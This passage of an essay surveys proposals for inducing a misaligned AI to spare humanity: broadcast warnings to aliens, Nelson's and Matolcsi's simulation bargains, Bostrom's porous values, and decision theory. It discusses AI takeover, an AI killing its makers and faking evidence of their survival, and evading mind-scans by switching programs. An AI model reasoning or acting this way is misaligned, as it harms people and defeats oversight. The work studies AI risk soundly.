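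An AI might be small enough to send as a message. Turchin cites an estimate that a human mind amounts to about a gigabyte and assumes that an AI could be similar in size. At 100 bits a second, it would take about two and a half years to send. He also thinks such signals could outnumber honest ones. Humans spend around a hundred-millionth of their resources on messages to aliens, whereas an infected civilisation would spend most of its energy on them. He estimates that it would send as many signals as ten million healthy civilisations.

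He accepts that the attack makes sense only if an AI can fit into a signal and the recipients can build computers but do not yet have a powerful AI of their own, a stage that may last only a few decades. Ships must also be much slower than light, since otherwise the attacker could travel instead of sending a signal.

The speed of ships also determines how much time a warning could give its recipients. If they refuse to run programs from Earth, the AI has to send ships, which arrive later than the warning. The table gives the delay, assuming that the ships and the warning leave at about the same time.

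| Speed of ships | Star 50 light years away | Star 1,000 light years away | Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 450 years | 9,000 years | 22.5 million years |
| 50% of light speed | 50 years | 1,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 90% of light speed | 6 years | 111 years | 280,000 years |

Miller and Turchin therefore suggest aiming at distant targets first, including Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. In the discussion of their post, a defender of the idea assumes the aliens would have 280,000 years, and hopes they would use that time to build defences and then avenge us.

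Another participant objects that this is a race between two expanding spheres. If the defenders expand too, the two sides meet after about 140,000 years rather than 280,000. The defenders would be hopelessly outnumbered if stars were spread evenly through space, as the cube law assumes, but there are only small galaxies between Andromeda and our own. In 140,000 years the defenders could settle most of Andromeda, which has at least as many stars as the Milky Way, so the two sides might be fairly equal.

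The larger problem is that somebody in Andromeda has to be listening when the warning arrives. A commenter puts the chance that a warning helps anyone near enough to decode it at almost zero, because civilisations at the vulnerable stage are so short-lived. The reply is that the stakes are enormous and a broadcast costs very little. However, an AI could repeat its harmful signal for millions of years and catch each new civilisation as it developed radio. A warning that humans sent for a few weeks would protect only civilisations that were listening when it arrived, or that later learned of it from one that was.

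This also limits how far a warning could deter a takeover. Miller and Turchin argue that an AI will accept less risk if it expects to expand more slowly afterwards. In a given time, ships at 90% of light speed can fill at most 0.9³, or 73%, of the volume that signals can reach, so a warning could reduce the AI's prize by at most 27%. Suppose an AI already has half of what a successful takeover would give it, and would lose everything if it failed. It would then try if its chance of success were above 50%. A warning that took away the full 27% would raise that threshold to 69%, but one that took away 1% would raise it only to 50.5%. One commenter thinks that a warning would instead make the AI hurry, since waiting would give the recipients longer to prepare.

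The warning could do harm if it gave the idea of building AI to aliens who had never considered it. It could also lead aliens to reject a program that would have saved them. Turchin calculates that a civilisation with only a 1% chance of surviving would be 50 times as likely to survive if it ran a program from space that had a 50% chance of saving it and a 50% chance of killing it. Desperate aliens might therefore ignore our warning, and a harmful signal would be most likely to succeed with them.

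### Does it matter how the AI reasons?

The LessWrong contributor who compared our fate to that of whales argues that a misaligned AI could have reasons to keep humans alive even if nobody broadcasts, a policy the contributor calls "preserve progenitors". Because killing everyone is irreversible, sparing them keeps the AI's options open until it knows who else exists. Civilisations it meets later might also see its makers' survival as a sign of restraint and be more willing to deal with it. On some models, fast-expanding civilisations are rare now but will eventually meet, so an AI might expect such encounters even if the sky looks empty.

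How much these reasons matter depends on the AI's decision theory. An AI that follows CDT has a reason to spare humans only while it expects this to cause something it wants, such as being accepted by something like Bostrom's cosmic host or avoiding retaliation.

An AI that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) spares its makers if doing so would be evidence that its own future will go well. But it could also conclude that ruthless AIs are the ones that survive, in which case killing its makers would be stronger evidence of a good future.

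The contributor thinks the case is strongest for an AI that follows FDT, which might see its own choice as linked to how similar AIs treat their makers. This link isn't enough for an AI that wants only paperclips, because it gains nothing when a distant AI spares its own makers. It gains if the same reasoning also leads powerful AIs to spare weaker ones, as in Oesterheld's line of players, since it might one day be the weaker one.

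A broadcast does not strengthen this link. Its only possible effect is to make retaliation or reward more likely. Followers of all three theories would take that into account, but it matters most to followers of CDT, whom the contributor considers least likely to spare us.

Observers would also have to be able to tell how humans were faring. The contributor quotes a friend's question: "What if we were just nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras?" An AI might find it cheaper to kill everyone and fake the evidence. If observers detect a fake with probability f, and faking costs almost nothing, the AI should spare its makers only if

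f × p × L > c.

When p × L is ten times c, f must be above 10%. The contributor has no strong answer to this problem but suggests that an AI that really had kept its makers alive would want to make that easy to check, for example by inviting outside observers.

Observers could perhaps read the AI's mind instead. MSRayne's pledge relies on this, because an AI has to check the other's source code for the pledge. A commenter on MSRayne's post warns that an AI could run one program most of the time and switch to another when a scanner came near. The case for "preserve progenitors" faces a related difficulty. If AIs could safely read each other's minds, ours might discover that the alien AI had killed its own makers and didn't care what had happened to us. The contributor replies that opening one's mind to a stranger is dangerous, so the uncertainty would remain. Mind-reading could also help us,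 because an AI that had killed its makers couldn't hide it from observers who did care.

Even if an AI spared people, it might keep them at bare subsistence, without freedom or any say in their future. The contributor describes the result as "at best, a conditional and temporary reprieve", and notes that on some moral views a long, joyless existence would be worse than a quick end.

### Pledges and threats

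MSRayne's plan depends on threats, and commenters doubted that these would work. One argued that an agent following FDT should ignore blackmail. Suppose a threatener gains 10 if the target gives in, and loses 1 by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. The threat is then worth making if the target gives in more than one time in eleven. If the target is known never to give in, the threatener can only expect to lose 1. An AI that reasons this way may refuse every demand, including a demand to treat its makers well, so that nobody has a reason to threaten it.

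Some of the consequences an AI might face are not threats in this sense. A civilisation that meets an AI which has killed its makers may fight it because it looks dangerous, whether or not the civilisation could have influenced the AI's earlier behaviour. The AI can't remove that risk by refusing to give in to threats. Miller and Turchin's rule also relies partly on rewards, which an AI has no similar reason to resist. But humans promise in return to reward well-behaved alien AIs, and they could keep this promise only if they still controlled Earth or its AI. If the AI took over, it would decide whether to keep the promise.

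A threat can also provoke someone other than its target. The same commenter compares the pledge to a "hawk" strategy in game theory, which works only if the other side backs down. A misaligned alien AI might already be expanding towards us, and we would be announcing our hostility while we were still weak. MSRayne had not thought of this, and agreed that it might end any chance of a compromise.

One commenter objected to the rule against civilisations that don't join, because some might solve alignment by a method that left no way to add a pledge. MSRayne replied that a reasonable attempt should be enough, but the commenter asked whether aliens should try even if they would almost certainly fail and might make their AI misaligned. Another commenter rejected creating things only because an enemy hates them, and called it the worst thing anyone could do. MSRayne eventually conceded that the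 plan was "a really horrible idea", but still thought that sending information about alignment might be worthwhile.

### Does anyone need to transmit?

An AI on Earth will probably learn of any such message from the internet, where it can read the same words whether or not anyone transmits them. Miller and Turchin rely on this when they say the message would become part of an AI's training data and might lead it to take aliens more seriously. *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), a letter posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, aims for a similar effect without a transmitter by asking future AIs to be kind to life on Earth. The post invites readers to discuss which arguments an AI might accept and how to get such letters to influence real systems.

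A critic on the same forum argued that transmitting Miller and Turchin's warning would change nothing, because advanced civilisations could already be watching Earth and would probably know about dangerous AI anyway.

A defender replied that the aim is to improve our bargaining position with an AI on Earth, which will at first be very uncertain about aliens. The defender compared the broadcast to shouting through an open window that a man called Jack is in the room and about to kill you. You don't know whether any police are outside, but you hope Jack will reconsider.

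The comparison does show why transmitting might matter. If you only wrote the words down and showed them to Jack, he would know that nobody outside had read them. A shout gives him a reason to worry because somebody may have heard it. Similarly, an AI that reads a published warning knows that the warning can have reached distant aliens only if somebody transmitted it or the aliens were already watching. For the broadcast to influence the AI, people therefore have to transmit the message and make sure the AI can find out that they did.

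But Jack has to worry that the police will arrive within minutes, while an AI might have thousands or millions of years before anyone came. The police can also investigate the crime as soon as they hear a shout, but aliens can't learn from a message sent now how an AI will treat us later. They can, however, learn that the AI had makers. An AI that had killed everyone could otherwise claim to have arisen in some other way, but aliens who had received the message would know to ask what had happened to the humans. Even so, the message adds little if they could have learned about us from our radar signals or city lights.

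The AI can also judge for itself how likely aliens are. A human message is no evidence that anyone lives near its targets, and a superintelligence would probably know more astronomy than the people who sent it. Miller and Turchin reply that the AI could not quickly rule aliens out, because a reply from Andromeda would take about five million years and civilisations might deliberately stay silent to keep misaligned AIs uncertain. However, the AI can kill its makers as soon as p × L falls below c, even if it isn't certain that it is alone, and it might make that judgement on its first day.

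MSRayne suggests another way humans could influence the AI's estimate. If humanity agreed on the pledge, the agreement would be some evidence that other civilisations make similar pledges, whether or not humanity could send it. The AI might then expect to meet AIs that punish the mistreatment of makers. Like the arguments for ECL, this one relies on linked choices. A pledge by a few forum users would be much weaker evidence than one by humanity as a whole.

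Transmitting the warning, rather than only publishing it, could also make aliens distrust honest messages from an aligned AI that humans build later. Miller and Turchin accept this, but add that aliens might see silence as selfish concealment. The loss of trust may be small, because if Turchin is right about harmful signals, a careful civilisation would refuse to run programs from strangers anyway. The warning would make less careful civilisations more suspicious, but those are the ones it is meant to protect.

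Campaigning for a broadcast could also make people who worry about AI look eccentric and harm their credibility. In the discussion, one reader wanted to see polls and focus groups before anyone went ahead. A supporter answered that someone with a private transmitter could act alone, and that a public debate would go on for years without agreement.

A small private transmission might not influence an AI, though. The AI could look up the transmitter's power, the beam's direction and the message's length, and work out who could have heard it. If nobody could have, the AI would have no more reason to spare us than if the senders had only published the text.

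## Whether successful civilisations would pay to save failed ones

Suppose three civilisations are about to build superintelligence, and each has a 50% chance of losing control of it and dying out. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three fail is only 12.5%. The civilisations could therefore insure one another. Any that succeeded would give misaligned AIs elsewhere something they wanted if those AIs spared their makers. If the AIs accepted, each civilisation's risk of dying out would fall from 50% to 12.5%.

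Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave this example in a debate about a LessWrong post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). The insurance can work through acausal trade, so the civilisations don't need to be able to receive each other's signals.

### Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson proposed an early version in 2007. He imagined that in 2040 somebody accidentally builds an AI whose only goal is to calculate a number to 400 decimal places, and that it is about to turn the Earth into a computer to do so. Nelson's defence is for people to promise publicly, in advance, that if they build a friendly AI instead, they will have it create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations. They will let the copy finish its calculation if it holds back from destroying humanity, and switch it off if it tries.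 The real rogue AI will have read the promise on the internet, and can't be sure that it isn't the copy.

Nelson developed the idea on a blog whose posts include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In one example, Alice would build a friendly AI and Bob would build a dangerous one by mistake. Nobody knows which of them is which, so they toss a coin to decide who builds the AI. Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will simulate Bob's and reward it only if it treats people well. Bob's AI gets a payoff of 1 if it takes over ruthlessly and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves people their freedom. If it assigns probability q to being in Alice's simulation, its expected payoff is 1 − q for being ruthless and 0.999 for leaving people free, so it should leave them free if q is above 0.1%.

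The philosopher Adam Elga had made a similar argument about a human in 2004. In his example, a villain called Dr Evil learns that a duplicate of him exists and will be tortured unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not have surrendered.

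Nelson thought his plan had a small but not negligible chance of working. The AI might kill everyone before it considered whether it was in a simulation, or its makers might have programmed it to assume that it wasn't. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he added that perhaps nobody would bother to run the simulations, even if they took few resources. He also suggested that people leave the details to the friendly AI by promising to carry out whichever promise would have worked best, as long as it took no more than about 0.001% of their later resources.

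### A goal that outsiders can satisfy

Nelson's promise works only if the AI takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, proposed designing the AI so that other superintelligences could influence it using few resources. The "Hail Mary" is a last resort for programmers who can't work out in time how to give an AI human values. They would make it want to follow the lead of superintelligences elsewhere, in the hope that some of those care about people.

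To do this, they would give the AI what Bostrom calls a porous value, which covers a huge region but takes up very little of it. For example, the AI might want every distant superintelligence to make a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI can't make those cookies itself, but each distant superintelligence can make one with very few resources. In return, the AI lets them influence what it does on Earth.

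Suppose that the rest of the design fails and the AI wants paperclips. Leaving out a tiny extra term, Bostrom gives its utility as

U = U₁ × (1 + 0.1 × U₂),

where U₁ measures its paperclips and U₂ is the share of distant superintelligences that make a cookie. Raising U₂ from zero to 1% raises U by 0.1%. An AI with 100 billion galaxies would therefore give up as many as 100 million of them in exchange. Bostrom then assumes that the distant superintelligences capture 1% of this gain, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence within that group. That leaves 100 galaxies for humans. (Bostrom gets a thousand, because he puts the AI's maximum price at a billion galaxies, ten times what his formula gives.)

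Distant helpers may know nothing about the particular people on Earth, but they can reward the AI here, which does know about them, for helping. This arrangement is harder to design, because programmers who can't specify human values still have to specify a cookie that other superintelligences can guess and less advanced civilisations can't. The AI might also refuse to help if superintelligences elsewhere would make enough cookies of the right kind for other AIs anyway.

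### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi returns to simulations, but relies mainly on rewards. If humans build a superintelligence that shares their values and settle much of the reachable universe, he wants them to do the following:

1. Simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI, well enough that a young AI can't tell that it is in a simulation.
2. Wait for a misaligned AI to take over one of these societies.
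3. Give the AI ten real planets if it leaves people alone, prevents other dangerous AIs, and rewrites itself so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. Stop the AI if it harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation. It can then expect at most a computer to run on.

The AI must rewrite itself before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in the real world. If it later discovers that it is, it will already have bound itself to spare people.

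An AI that values all planets equally gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. With q as its credence that it is in such a simulation, it should spare people if

10q > 1 − q, that is, if q > 1/11, or about 9%.

More simulations raise q. Let s be the share of civilisations like ours that keep control of their AI, and n the number of simulations each of them runs. Then q is sn/(sn + 1 − s), and the condition becomes

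10 × n × s > 1 − s.

If half of civilisations succeed, each needs to run only one simulation. If only one in a thousand succeeds, each has to run a hundred simulations and give the AI a thousand planets in total, ten for each simulation. Only the total matters, so a single simulation with a prize of a thousand planets would work just as well. Soares and Greenblatt both point out that an AI that cares about the world outside the simulation should ignore how many copies of it exist. Matolcsi accepts this, but would still run many simulations in case the AI reasons differently.

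The number of copies could matter to an AI that cares only about its own reward. As in Nelson's example, even a small chance of losing everything might be enough to make it behave. But anyone with enough computers can run copies, so the AI might obey whoever ran the most. Greenblatt expects others to exploit such an AI until it has nothing left, and Matolcsi came to agree that humans were unlikely to get much from one. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* continued the discussion of such AIs in February 2026 and linked to Matolcsi's post.

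Rival simulators are also a problem for the basic offer. One reader suggested that a victorious AI could run its own simulations and reward young AIs for ignoring humans. Let r be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation of this kind, with the same prize of ten planets. Sparing people is then worthwhile only if

10q > (1 − q − r) + 10r.

At q = 20%, the AI should accept if r is zero but not if r is 15%. Matolcsi thinks humans would outbid such rivals, because many people would give up several planets to save Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally would not give up more than one planet to gain one.

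The offer has other limits. An AI racing to take over might still kill billions of people if that improved its chances, or might want something so cruel that nobody would give it planets. The simulations could also be full of suffering people. Matolcsi would prefer to use unconscious imitations or volunteer actors or, failing that, to give the simulated people an afterlife so good that they would be glad to have existed.

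### Why should the AI share anything?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued against such hopes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He thinks people misunderstand FDT when they expect agents that follow it to be friendly to one another. An FDT agent that wants paperclips cooperates only when cooperating gets it more paperclips.

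Suppose people have locked such an AI in a box and will release it if it promises them half the universe. They study it, decide that it is 50% likely to keep its word, and let it out. An AI that intended to cheat would have looked the same and also been released, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its word. Soares adds that the AI could hide a password in a part of its mind that people don't understand. A superintelligence that found the password would know it could trade with this AI, while people who missed it would get nothing. People who could read a mind well enough to verify its promises could probably build a friendly AI instead.

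Soares thinks asking for less doesn't help much. To refuse to give up even a single star, the AI would have to be almost certain that people couldn't tell whether it would give one up. He estimates that it would need about 75 bits of evidence, which he thinks a superintelligence could gather by studying how humans work.

This is a strong argument against bargains with the people who release an AI, but the successful civilisations in Matolcsi's plan have their own superintelligence and can watch what the simulated AI does before they reward it. His plan fails only if the AI recognises that its world is real or decides that the reward is too small.

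Soares expects the AI to recognise the real world. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and an AI could check this by factoring very large numbers. This test would expose a simulation run on today's computers. But Matolcsi's simulators would control much of a universe, could interfere with the AI's senses or even its thoughts, and could if necessary use real planets under a fake sky. The AI would also have to give up the reward in order to run the test.

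Soares also argues that an FDT agent would ignore any threat to punish it in a simulation. Matolcsi agrees that people shouldn't threaten AIs and says his offer leaves the AI better off than if nobody had simulated it.

### Could the survivors afford it?

Soares raises a more serious difficulty in a comment that Matolcsi quotes. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, some with much more weight than others. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today, because the problem might be easy enough that nearly all of them succeed, or so hard that nearly all fail.

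Suppose success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. The branches that succeed then have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, or one part in 38 billion trillion. On Soares's figures, that is roughly one star's share of everything an AI could reach. An AI that values matter equally in every branch would therefore value the survivors' entire universe at about one star, so it would have little reason to give up a star even if they offered everything they had.

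The number of events they could cover depends on how much they must give up for each one. Matolcsi asks for only a planet, and a star has about 330,000 times as much mass. But sparing people might also slow the AI down, since it could launch its ships sooner if it stripped the Earth for materials. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently beyond reach. If rival civilisations are expanding towards us, he thinks the loss could be as much as one part in a hundred million.

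| What sparing people costs the AI | Share of the reachable universe | Even-odds events at which the survivors' whole universe just covers it |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 1 in 10²⁸ | about 93 |
| One star | 1 in 4 × 10²² | about 75 |
| A year's delay, no rivals | 1 in 5 billion | about 32 |
| A year's delay, rivals nearby | 1 in 100 million | about 27 |

Greenblatt and Matolcsi argued that the survivors' weight can't be close to 2⁻⁷⁵ if Soares's own work is worth doing. Suppose the risk of disaster would be one in ten billion higher if he had never been born. A single quantum event decades ago could have decided whether someone like him was born, so one event can shift the risk by about that much. One in ten billion is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵, and would easily be enough to compensate the AI for a planet. But it is only half of what the AI would lose from a year's delay, even in the case with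 the smaller loss, so the argument doesn't show that the survivors could compensate the AI for sparing living people if that slowed it down.

Soares replied that 75 was the point at which a civilisation can no longer buy a star, not an estimate. He still guessed that it would take more than 75 events to save us starting from now, but thought that 75 would very probably be enough starting from fifty years ago, because those events could change who was born. Starting from an earlier date therefore gives more survivors, but it also gives them more failed civilisations to rescue, and they feel less connected to us.

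### Guessing what a lost AI wanted

A successful civilisation also has to offer something that the failed civilisation's AI values. One failed civilisation might have built an AI that values paperclips, and another an AI that values giant gold obelisks. If it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of goals, far too many for one civilisation to satisfy.

Matolcsi answers that each surviving branch can use a quantum device to pick at random which possible AI's goals to reward. An AI whose goals turn up in one failed branch out of 10³⁰ then also gets a reward in one surviving branch out of 10³⁰, so the ratio of what it receives to what it gives up stays the same.

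Soares objected that the survivors' guesses would mostly describe civilisations that never existed, leaving almost nothing for the AIs that did. Matolcsi replied that a real AI is just as ignorant, because it can't tell whether details such as its planet's gravity or its maker's name are the kind that really occur or only the kind a simulator found plausible. Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet on the question, to be decided by judges. While the two were settling the terms, Soares conceded that his argument was wrong. He also accepted that survivors could avoid guessing by watching planets in their own territory where life had evolved, and waiting for somebody there to launch a misaligned AI.

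### Insurance or charity

Even if successful civilisations had enough resources to save failed ones, they might want to use them for something else. Soares guesses that one large universe is more than twice as enjoyable as two small ones, so trading away half of one would be a loss. Matolcsi replies that not everybody has to agree. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 80 people would own one part in a hundred million, which is the higher figure for compensating a year's delay. Giving ten times as much would take 800 people.

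Matolcsi admits he may feel differently once he is safe and a million years have passed. One reader compared his promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. But other readers warned that commitments in acausal trade could invite blackmail, so he weakened his promise. He now says he will remember how frightening this period was, and will support the scheme unless a serious new objection comes up.

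Greenblatt prefers to think of the payments as insurance that civilisations would want before they knew how they would fare. Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour in his throat who asks to join an insurance pool. He argues that a competent civilisation could think a little longer and realise that it didn't need the cover. Greenblatt answers that it should want to agree before finding out whether it does. Soares says this sounds like a contract that becomes void if you read the small print, and that a careful civilisation would distrust it.

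They also disagree about how strongly failures are correlated. If all three civilisations in Greenblatt's example succeed or fail together, no survivor is left to help when help is needed, and the insurance is worthless. Greenblatt thinks that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1% of the civilisations that look about as competent as ours would keep control. At 0.1%, each survivor would have to save about a thousand failed civilisations. If saving each one took a hundred-millionth of a universe, the survivor would use 0.001% of its resources, which is the limit Nelson set in 2007.

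The title of a May 2025 post that links to Matolcsi's raises the question of whether civilisations that can rescue each other should randomise their choices. This could help if there were two methods for building a safe AI and only one worked. If every civilisation chose the same method, there would be a 50% chance that they all failed, but if each tossed a coin, about half would succeed and could pay to save the others. Randomising wouldn't help if none of them could carry out either method.

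Soares expects any rescue to come mainly from aliens that the AI meets. After accepting that buyers could watch real planets, he pointed out that they could approach the AI and buy its makers without hiding or simulating anything. An AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to keep scans of people's brains, but not necessarily to leave anyone alive, so he still thinks it fair to say that the AI kills everyone.

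Some of the buyers might be kind, while others might want human minds for purposes we would hate. Soares had implied that the share of aliens acting under something like an insurance contract was vanishingly small, but he conceded that it was not. He still expected other buyers to matter more. Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to save people. His wild guess was that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the risks and a 20% chance on Soares's.

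The kind of rescue depends heavily on how much the AI would have to give up. Greenblatt notes that most of the AI's loss comes from keeping people alive during and soon after the takeover, when it would lose much less by killing and scanning them. Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets for living people and only two for scans that it keeps running in a virtual world. But if keeping people alive delays the AI by a year, it loses about three galaxies by Ord's estimate, so eight extra planets won't persuade it to keep them alive.

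### What would a broadcast add?

Like most agents in ECL, most of the civilisations that would help could never receive a signal from Earth. They would have to guess whether Earth had sent one, as they would with other details of our world.

The AI has to learn that civilisations like ours might give up resources to save failed ones, but it can read that on the internet. Matolcsi says he wrote his post mainly to give a future AI this evidence. The article *Message to Any Future AI* argues that the AI reading it is probably inside a simulation that tests its benevolence, with an unknown number of further simulations around it. One of Matolcsi's readers expected an AI to ignore such texts, since the internet is full of nonsense. Transmitting the texts into space would not help, because it would give no evidence of what people would do with a universe.

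A broadcast could matter more to a civilisation close enough to receive it. Bostrom considers whether distant superintelligences could set up beacons for newly built AIs to follow, and notes that these superintelligences would know too little about us to help particular people. He also argues that we couldn't use our DNA to attract helpers who resemble us. The plan would be to build an AI that wants others to make copies of the human genome, which only species like ours should know. This would fail in a small universe because nobody else has our genome. In a large one, so many species would try the same plan that almost any genome would satisfy some AI somewhere, so helpers couldn't single out AIs built by species like their own.

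A received message would solve this problem. Its direction would show where the senders lived, and its contents could identify them. Picking out one civilisation from 10³⁰ takes about 100 bits, which the Arecibo transmitter could have sent in ten seconds. The recipients could then look for the AI that came from Earth and offer to buy its makers from it. If the senders had explained that people wanted to live freely on Earth, the recipients could offer the AI more for allowing that than for stored scans.

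This would be ordinary trade, and it would require the recipients to survive until they met the AI and still want to help. Faked evidence would be a problem here too, because an AI that had kept no scans could invent humans to sell. A detailed message might not expose the fraud, since the AI could have read the message too.

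## Whether distant choices are linked to ours

Buying people back from an AI would involve only ordinary cause and effect. The hopes attached to the SETI paradox, ECL and insurance between civilisations depend on our decision being connected with decisions that no signal from us could affect.

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) deny that such a connection can give us a reason to act. They argue that, as in the prisoner's dilemma, we are better off keeping our resources whatever the others do. Philosophers call this a dominance argument and have mostly tested it on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

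### Newcomb's problem

A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor that is usually right put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both.

Let r be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only that box is worth 1,000,000r dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000,000r + 1,000 dollars. *Egan and Agents* explains that a causal theorist ignores the evidence her choice provides and uses the same probabilities for both options, so taking both always comes out ahead. A friend who could see into the opaque box would also tell her to take both, whatever it held.

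A follower of EDT lets the probabilities depend on the act. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box is better when

1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000, that is, when p > 50.05%.

With a predictor that is right 80% of the time, she can expect $800,000 from one box and $201,000 from both.

Players who take one box usually leave richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewarded these players in advance for being irrational, and that they then chose the worse of two good options. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% taking one. Most of the rest were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

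The evidential answer becomes more tempting if the player can practise with play money. She might play a hundred rounds, changing her mind at the last second in some of them, and find the opaque box full whenever she takes it alone and empty whenever she takes both. It would then seem odd to ignore this pattern when she plays for real money.

### An exact copy

A case without a predictor is a stronger challenge to CDT. Suppose someone copies a deterministic AI program and runs the two copies light years apart on identical inputs. Each wants money only for itself, and can either send the other $1 million or take $1,000. If a copy starts 1% confident that the other will send the money, then under CDT taking has an expected value of $11,000 and sending has an expected value of $10,000.

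But unless the hardware fails, both copies do the same thing, so the program should expect $1 million if it sends and $1,000 if it takes. CDT prefers taking because it compares outcomes in which the copies act differently, and those can't happen when the hardware works.

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, gives an example with neither a predictor nor a copy. You must take one of two bets on whether the past state of the world would cause you to take Bet 2.

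| | The past causes you to take Bet 2 | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | win $10 | lose $1 |
| **Bet 2** | win $1 | lose $10 |

Bet 1 pays more in both columns, and you cannot influence the past, so the dominance argument favours Bet 1. Yet in a deterministic world, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is not persuaded by cases like these. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he discusses Twinky and her clone, who each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz thinks Twinky should confess. He accepts that twins who stay silent do better, but in his view this is because some situations reward people for being irrational.

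Schwarz would rather change what agents care about than how they reason. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she compares their combined years in prison. If the clone stays silent, they serve 2 years in total if Twinky also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve 10 years whatever Twinky does. Silence is therefore never worse, even under CDT. Likewise, a follower of CDT who cares about what distant beings value can help them, but she has no reason to expect anything in return.

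Schwarz's main target is FDT. Under FDT, an agent judges an act by what would follow if FDT recommended it. What FDT recommends in a given problem is a mathematical fact, so for any act it doesn't recommend, the agent has to work out what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz points out that nobody has explained how to do this. The gap hardly matters for an exact copy, because the same program gives the same output. But for an alien whose reasoning only partly resembles ours, we would need to know how much of that reasoning would change if our own procedure gave a different answer, and FDT provides no method for working this out. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR, also rejects the idea that we should regard ourselves as algorithms rather than as particular people.

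EDT gives strange advice too. Suppose a homeowner receives a letter from a reliable predictor, who sends it only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay $1,000 on reading it, but not both. Paying is evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends it. But homeowners who would pay have termites just as often as those who wouldn't, and they receive more of these letters.

Someone unsure which theory is right might still follow EDT because more is at stake if it is true. Suppose helping distant agents returns ten times what we give up if EDT is right, and nothing if CDT is right. Helping is then the better bet for anyone who thinks EDT has more than a 10% chance of being right. With a million times as many linked agents, a chance of just over one in ten million would be enough. Many supporters of ECL dislike betting on theories they find absurd, and prefer to argue from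 the examples against CDT.

I think the copy example shows that an agent can sensibly treat its own choice as evidence about another's, but it doesn't show that any alien resembles us closely enough for this to matter.

### How strong is the link?

In ECL, the strength of a link is the d in the condition N × b × d > c. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* defines it from one agent's point of view, so a link need not be equally strong in both directions. For example, our choice might give us evidence about what a distant superintelligence does, even if its choice gives it no evidence about ours because it already knows what we do.

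This affects whom we should help. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's. If each helps the person their own choice is evidence about, Alice's helping Bob suggests only that Bob helps Carol. Alice does better to help Carol, whose choice is evidence about hers, since this suggests that Bob will follow the same rule and help Alice.

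An estimate of d should count only the evidence that our choice adds to what we already know. Critics of EDT often use a story in which a lesion causes both a craving to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to advise against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Defenders reply that a smoker can feel the craving, or "tickle", which is already evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds no further evidence.

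The same defence can remove the evidence a broadcast would give about other civilisations. Suppose either 60% or 20% of civilisations feel a strong urge to make contact, and we think the two possibilities equally likely. Civilisations with the urge transmit 90% of the time, and those without it 10%.

| What we know about Earth | Expected share of other civilisations that transmit |
|---|---|
| It stayed silent | 38% |
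| It transmitted | 48% |
| Its people feel the urge, but stayed silent | 50% |
| Its people feel the urge, and transmitted | 50% |

For an observer who knows only whether Earth transmitted, a transmission is encouraging evidence that aliens transmit too, but people who have already noticed their own urge to transmit learn nothing more about aliens by acting on it. Zaitsev's inference from human behaviour to alien behaviour could therefore be sound and still give humans no reason to transmit.

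The defence doesn't remove the link between exact copies, because both notice the same inclinations and neither knows what its reasoning will conclude until it has finished. But supporters of ECL can't accept the defence in its strongest form, in which people notice everything that shapes their decisions. Their decisions would then give them no new evidence, and EDT and CDT would lead to the same choices. ECL therefore needs the last steps of reasoning to be linked even between strangers.

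Many human reasons for transmitting don't meet this requirement. The snack company's 2008 advertisement is evidence mainly about other advertisers. A more philosophical motive can also limit the link to those who share it. For example, someone who votes because her vote is evidence about turnout learns mostly about the few voters who think this way, and very little about the millions who vote out of habit.

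In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler argues that links between people are fragile as well. He says two agents need compatible decision theories, similar ways of processing evidence, and similar evidence for their choices to be linked. In his example, Alice might react differently to the same argument depending on her mood or who tells her about it, so even her choices on Monday and Tuesday might not be linked.

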